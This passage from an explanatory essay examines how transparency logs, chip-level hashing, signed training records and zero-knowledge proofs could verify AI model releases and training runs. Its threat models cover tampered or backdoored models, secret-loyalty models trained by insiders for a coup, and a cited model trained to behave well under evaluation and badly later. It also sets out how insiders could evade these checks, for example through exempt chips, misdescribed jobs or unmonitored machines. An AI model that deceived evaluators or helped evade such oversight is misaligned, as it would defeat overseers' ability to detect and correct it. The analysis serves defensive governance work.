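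Strict rules for updates could make the false entry easier to notice. For example, the log could allow only one current hash for each model name. To get the altered copy accepted, the engineer would have to replace the genuine entry, and every other customer's software would then reject the genuine model. But developers usually introduce updates gradually, so the rule would have to allow both the old and new versions for a while, and the engineer could wait for any such changeover to log the altered copy.

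Customised models need a different rule, since each is supposed to differ from the rest. The ministry could test its version and countersign the log entry, and its software could reject any version without that signature. This would stop the engineer from making the switch alone, but the ministry would have to repeat its tests for every update. If the tests missed the flaw, the ministry would countersign the altered model.

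The developer's other staff would also need to compare the log with their own records of what they meant to release. If the developer runs the log itself, independent witnesses would have to countersign it to prevent the developer from showing different versions to different people.

### What a hash cannot show

In this example the developer has the role of the domain owner. It can recognise the log entry as a forgery because it knows that it did not order the altered model. This protection fails if the developer made the change deliberately, or if someone tampered with the training data before the release, because the entry is then genuine.

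The main objection to applying Certificate Transparency to AI models is that nobody can tell from a hash whether a model overlooks security flaws. Google could recognise a false certificate for google.com on sight, but a harmless correction to a model changes its hash just as completely as sabotage does. Having the weights helps only a little. Meiklejohn and colleagues concede that signing alone "tells the user no information about what a model actually does".

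The attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, shows that malicious software can carry a valid record. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, recounts that the first malicious releases in December 2024 came through the project's own automated release process. They therefore had valid signed statements of origin, and users who checked these would have found nothing wrong.

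The same case also supports the reply to the objection, because the records helped investigators reconstruct the attack even though they had not stopped it. The attackers uploaded a later batch of files with a stolen token, and those files had no such statements, so investigators could separate the two groups. In OpenSSF's case study, Mihai Maruseac of Google applies this argument to models, saying that if every claim about a model is tamper-proof and tied to an identity, investigators can start tracing its origins as soon as something goes wrong.

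Suppose a researcher discovers the overlooked flaw two years after the ministry began using the altered model. If the version's hash was logged, the researcher can use it to identify the faulty version, and the developer cannot claim that the tests involved a different one. The log also records the release date and the account that signed the release. If the ministry kept its servers' attestations, it can work out which of its software reviews used that version and repeat them. Other customers can check whether they received it without finding the flaw themselves.

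A logged model can be tested later only if a copy of its weights still exists, because nobody can test a model from its hash. Users of open models will often have kept a copy. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer could delete the weights, which is a good reason to deposit a copy elsewhere at release. A release log would not include models that a developer uses internally and never releases.

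## Proposals to log AI training runs

A model can be dangerous even if its developer never releases it. Suppose an executive and two engineers at an AI company secretly train a powerful model, or retrain a copy of an existing one, to serve the three of them. They could use it to break into other organisations' computers, or to help build later models that also serve them.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. Such groups used to need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems might do much of their work. The researchers worry about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the strongest models. They propose, among other remedies, that developers disclose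 more about what their models can do and how the models are meant to behave.

Several researchers have proposed keeping records of AI training itself, because a developer that is open about its official models could still have a secret one, and testing may not reveal a model's secret loyalty. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to behave well during evaluation and badly later.

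### Chips that record what they train

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme that later work often starts from. (Chinchilla was a large language model of 2022.) He was thinking mainly of governments that want to check whether companies, or other governments, obey rules on large training runs. His scheme works as follows:

1. Training a large model spreads its weights over many specialised chips. At random moments, the built-in software of each chip pauses the work, hashes the weights in the chip's memory and stores the hash where the owner cannot change it.
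2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors draw chips at random from a list of all the developer's chips. They look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of a run that would have led to those weights.

The moments have to be random because a developer who knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

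Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors repeat only parts of it. They choose two consecutive copies of the weights, train the earlier one on the data listed between them, and check whether the result is close to the later one, allowing for small rounding differences.

A dishonest developer might invent a transcript that passes this test. Researchers have broken the original version of the method, which was meant to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Shavit suggested requiring the developer to log a hash of its data and settings before the run begins, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. But in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the developer has no complete list to hash in advance. Shavit left a reliable test as an open problem.

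### How many chips to inspect

The formula for Chrome's spot checks also gives the chance that inspectors draw at least one chip used in a secret run. If the run uses a tenth of all the chips and the inspectors draw 30 at random, the chance is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. To catch the run, they must draw a chip that stored a hash during it. Shavit assumed that each chip would store a hash once every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of storing at least one in 30 days. This lowers the chance of catching the run from about 96% to 95%.

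Smaller runs are much harder to find. If a run uses one chip in a thousand, 30 draws have a 3% chance of finding it, and inspectors need about 2,300 draws for a 90% chance. The table gives Shavit's estimates of the number of inspections needed each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. He assumed NVIDIA's H100 chips working at full speed.

| Computation in the run | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
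| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10²³ operations (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10²⁵ operations | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 60 | 6,020 |

The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations. Shavit calculated that if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching training runs of that size would take about 232,000 inspections a year. This would need 232 inspectors doing 1,000 inspections each, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

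All these figures hold only if the inspectors' list contains every chip. If the secret run uses only unlisted chips, inspectors have no chance of catching it, however many chips they sample from the list. Shavit proposed counting chips at the factory and recording each change of owner, which he thought feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all.

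The list is less of a problem if the culprits are employees using their company's own chips, since the company should know what it owns. But those employees might control the inventory or find chips that the rules exempt. Shavit expected some exemptions because the chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which inspectors can't easily distinguish from training. If 5% of a company's 100,000 H100s were exempt, those 5,000 chips could in theory perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, enough to exceed the EU's threshold.

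No developer is known to use the scheme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated logging weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

### Records of declared runs

Other projects are meant for developers who want to prove how they trained a model. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the company Mithril Security released AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers, to record hashes of the software on the machine. The module then signs a certificate that ties the finished weights to hashes of the code and data.

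Millet explains in *AICert v1.0* that Mithril had earlier altered an open model to spread false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face, and that standard tests did not expose the change. AICert would let users see that such a model lacked a valid certificate. But it worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on Microsoft's Azure cloud with public data, and no outsider had audited it. Aguirre and Millet wrote that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). They also acknowledged that the project did not yet address how to detect poisoned data, so a certificate can show which data went into a model but not whether that data was poisoned.

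*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) came closer to a certificate log. Its system records each stage of a model's development, from data preparation to deployment, in a Merkle tree built on Sigstore's log, Rekor. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data. In tests on small fine-tuning jobs, the system added less than 8% to training time. It did not yet fully cover the graphics processors that do most of the computation in large runs, and its security analysis assumes that the log operator is honest.

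Two proposals from 2026 also produce signed training records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* has developers sign statements about their data, code and settings through Sigstore and attach them to the hash of the released model. In *AIBoMGen*, the platform that runs the training job collects this information, which means trusting the platform's operator instead of the developer.

#### Replaying one step in a hundred

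In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested their system on larger models, with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. Their software writes a signed record of every training step, links it to the previous record, and replays a random 1% of the steps to check them. Replay alone has a 1% chance of exposing a trainer who falsifies one step, a 63% chance for 100 steps, and a 99% chance for about 460. A compact fingerprint of the weights provides another check between replays. On the largest model, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

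Liu and Sharma built this system to make published research easier to trust, and they run a public leaderboard of certified runs. The system might also catch an engineer who adds undeclared data to an official run. The fast version relies on a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's own computer, and assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it, though a skilled insider would have strong reason to try. The system also can't detect a separate, undeclared run.

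Few of these proposals draw directly on certificate logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency as its model, but it describes a log of AI agents' actions on a computer, not of training runs. Nobody appears to have tested a public log of training runs at a leading AI developer.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to show that it followed a declared procedure while keeping its data and weights secret. Earlier estimates were that this would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design that they expect to add only about 2 to 10% to the computation for training, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

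The developer first publishes a hash that covers the data, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During the run it also publishes hashes of selected intermediate results. Meanwhile, a device belonging to the auditor hashes the traffic between the machines, because otherwise the developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor can then demand three types of proof:

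- A genesis proof ties the declaration to real work. The auditor picks random items from the declared data, and the developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the declared procedure.
- An in-training step proof checks a later moment. The auditor names a step and some of the numbers computed in it, and the developer repeats the calculation and proves that it matches the published hashes.
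- An ex-ante attestation holds the run to a limit set in advance, for example on total computation. Each step proof adds the cost of that step to a running total, and the proof fails if the total exceeds the limit.

The design avoids most of the checking work by sampling. If 1% of the numbers in a large table are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. A developer who secretly trains on twice the declared data has to use undeclared items in half of the steps. Seven random checks of the inputs would expose this with 99% probability (1 − 2⁻⁷).

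Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that making a $100 million training run auditable would add $2 million to $10 million to its cost. Most of this comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, which repeatable safety tests also require. They measured a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, and applied that figure to a 405-billion-parameter model trained on 16,384 chips. Proving one complete training step of the larger model would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000, so the auditor would mostly ask for smaller proofs.

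The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years (mid-2029), compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. Thirteen open problems remain. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a full language model, even one with only a million parameters, in the arithmetic that AI chips use. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the protocol.

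The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that send each word to a few specialised parts of the network, although leading developers increasingly use all three. Hardware faults are also a problem, because a large run may have hundreds of unnoticed errors like the flipped bit that ended DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, and a saboteur could try to disguise deliberate changes as hardware faults.

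### What would refuse an unlogged run

A forged website certificate has to be presented to a browser to be of any use, which gives the browser a chance to reject it, but the three insiders never have to present their model to anyone. Shavit suggested that responsible companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs, but he recognised that this would not prove they hadn't also trained models they did not disclose.

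A training log therefore needs someone or something to refuse unlogged runs at a point the insiders cannot avoid:

| Where the check happens | What follows if the log entry is missing | How insiders might avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | The chip stops working | Use old or exempt chips, or alter the chip's software |
| Cloud providers | The provider does not rent out its chips | Use the company's own data centre, or misdescribe the job |
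| Regulators | The company pays a fine | Keep the run secret |
| Customers | Nobody buys the model | Never sell it |

The closest match to the browser's rule is a version of Shavit's scheme in which a chip signs each hash, sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, and resumes work only when the server acknowledges it. The acknowledgement would serve the same purpose for a training run as an SCT does for a certificate. Chipmakers can enforce such restrictions, and NVIDIA has already used built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its processors. But every chipmaker would have to take part, and a fault in the server could halt legitimate training runs.

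Experience with other disclosure laws suggests that regulators could not enforce a training log by fines alone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules on AI training data with American food labeling. In 1994 a random check found that 48% of products had incorrect vitamin A and C content on their labels, yet between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration won only two court orders against misleading labels.

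California requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, but the law names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, breaches of transparency rules can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Even large fines deter omissions only if someone discovers them. Shen and colleagues point out that without knowing what to look for, it is very hard to verify that a developer has reported all its data. They add that honest disclosure can invite lawsuits over copyright or privacy, so a developer may prefer to risk the smaller penalty for omitting data. Insiders plotting to seize power would risk far more than a lawsuit by logging a training run honestly.

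### What could be public

Full training records, like the entries in the proposed national registries, would be too sensitive to publish. A public log entry could instead contain hashes, times and a rough measure of the computation used. Outsiders could check that nobody had changed or removed the entry, but could not tell what the run was for.

Shavit proposed letting inspectors check the developer's secrets without seeing them. The developer first hands over only hashes of the training transcript. Later, it loads the transcript itself into a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Programs there check the transcript against the hashes, repeat parts of the training and test whether the run broke any rules. The inspectors learn only the results. Under the zero-knowledge design, the developer wouldn't have to load its secrets into a shared cluster,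 but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the public data would still reveal the model's number of layers and approximate size.

Companies may want to keep the existence of a training run secret. If a public log listed runs promptly, competitors could learn when a company had started training a large new model, much as anyone can now learn the names of companies' private servers from certificate logs. A delay of several months would protect the company's plans but give insiders that long to act before the run became public. A compromise would be to publish the hash immediately and give the details to inspectors, but the public would then rely on the inspectors to spot anything wrong.

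### Who could recognise a bad entry

A domain's owner knows which certificates they ordered. For a training run, the nearest equivalent is the developer's own staff, some of whom know which projects are approved. If an entry showed 3,000 chips running for twelve days on a project that nobody recognised, they could ask who had started it. This would work best if many employees could read the log and no executive could authorise a run alone.

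An executive involved in the plot could tell colleagues that the training run was a confidential project. An outside inspector with the right to see the transcript would be harder to deflect with that excuse, and might notice training examples that rewarded obedience to one person, but could still miss subtler changes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how AI and cryptography overlap, argues that recording a model's origins does not make the model trustworthy. It notes that no generally effective method exists for finding backdoors added during training, even with access to the weights.

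### Fine-tuning and small runs

The insiders may not need a large run, because fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computation than training one from the start. Suppose they use 100 of the company's 100,000 chips for one day. If each chip stores a hash once every ten days on average, inspectors who check 30 chips at random have about a 0.3% chance of finding one with a hash from this run.

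The result is very different if the chips report every hash to a central server. The 100 chips would produce about ten hashes that day, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing none. The insiders would have to supply a transcript for each hash or explain why they had none. The developer would need to keep transcripts even for small experiments, and somebody would have to match them all to the hashes. Inspectors would still have to visit the chips, since the insiders might have tampered with the ones they used.

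Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning are more developed than those for full training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines such proofs with records of which data the developer was allowed to use. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, another system takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a common kind of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove. An honest developer could accept that delay, but insiders would not produce a proof.

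Checks on how models are used could help with this. Shavit noted that chips could also record a model's weights while it answers requests. If the insiders ran a secretly altered model on the company's monitored chips, the chips would record hashes with no matching transcript, even if the insiders had trained the model elsewhere.

They could avoid this by copying the weights to ordinary computers, which Shavit deliberately left out of his scheme. He considered monitoring people's own machines ethically unacceptable, and argued that the most advanced models would probably continue to need large numbers of specialised chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly start with the initial training of large models because every fine-tuned version descends from it. Neither approach covers insiders who already have a powerful model and need only a small training run to change its loyalties.
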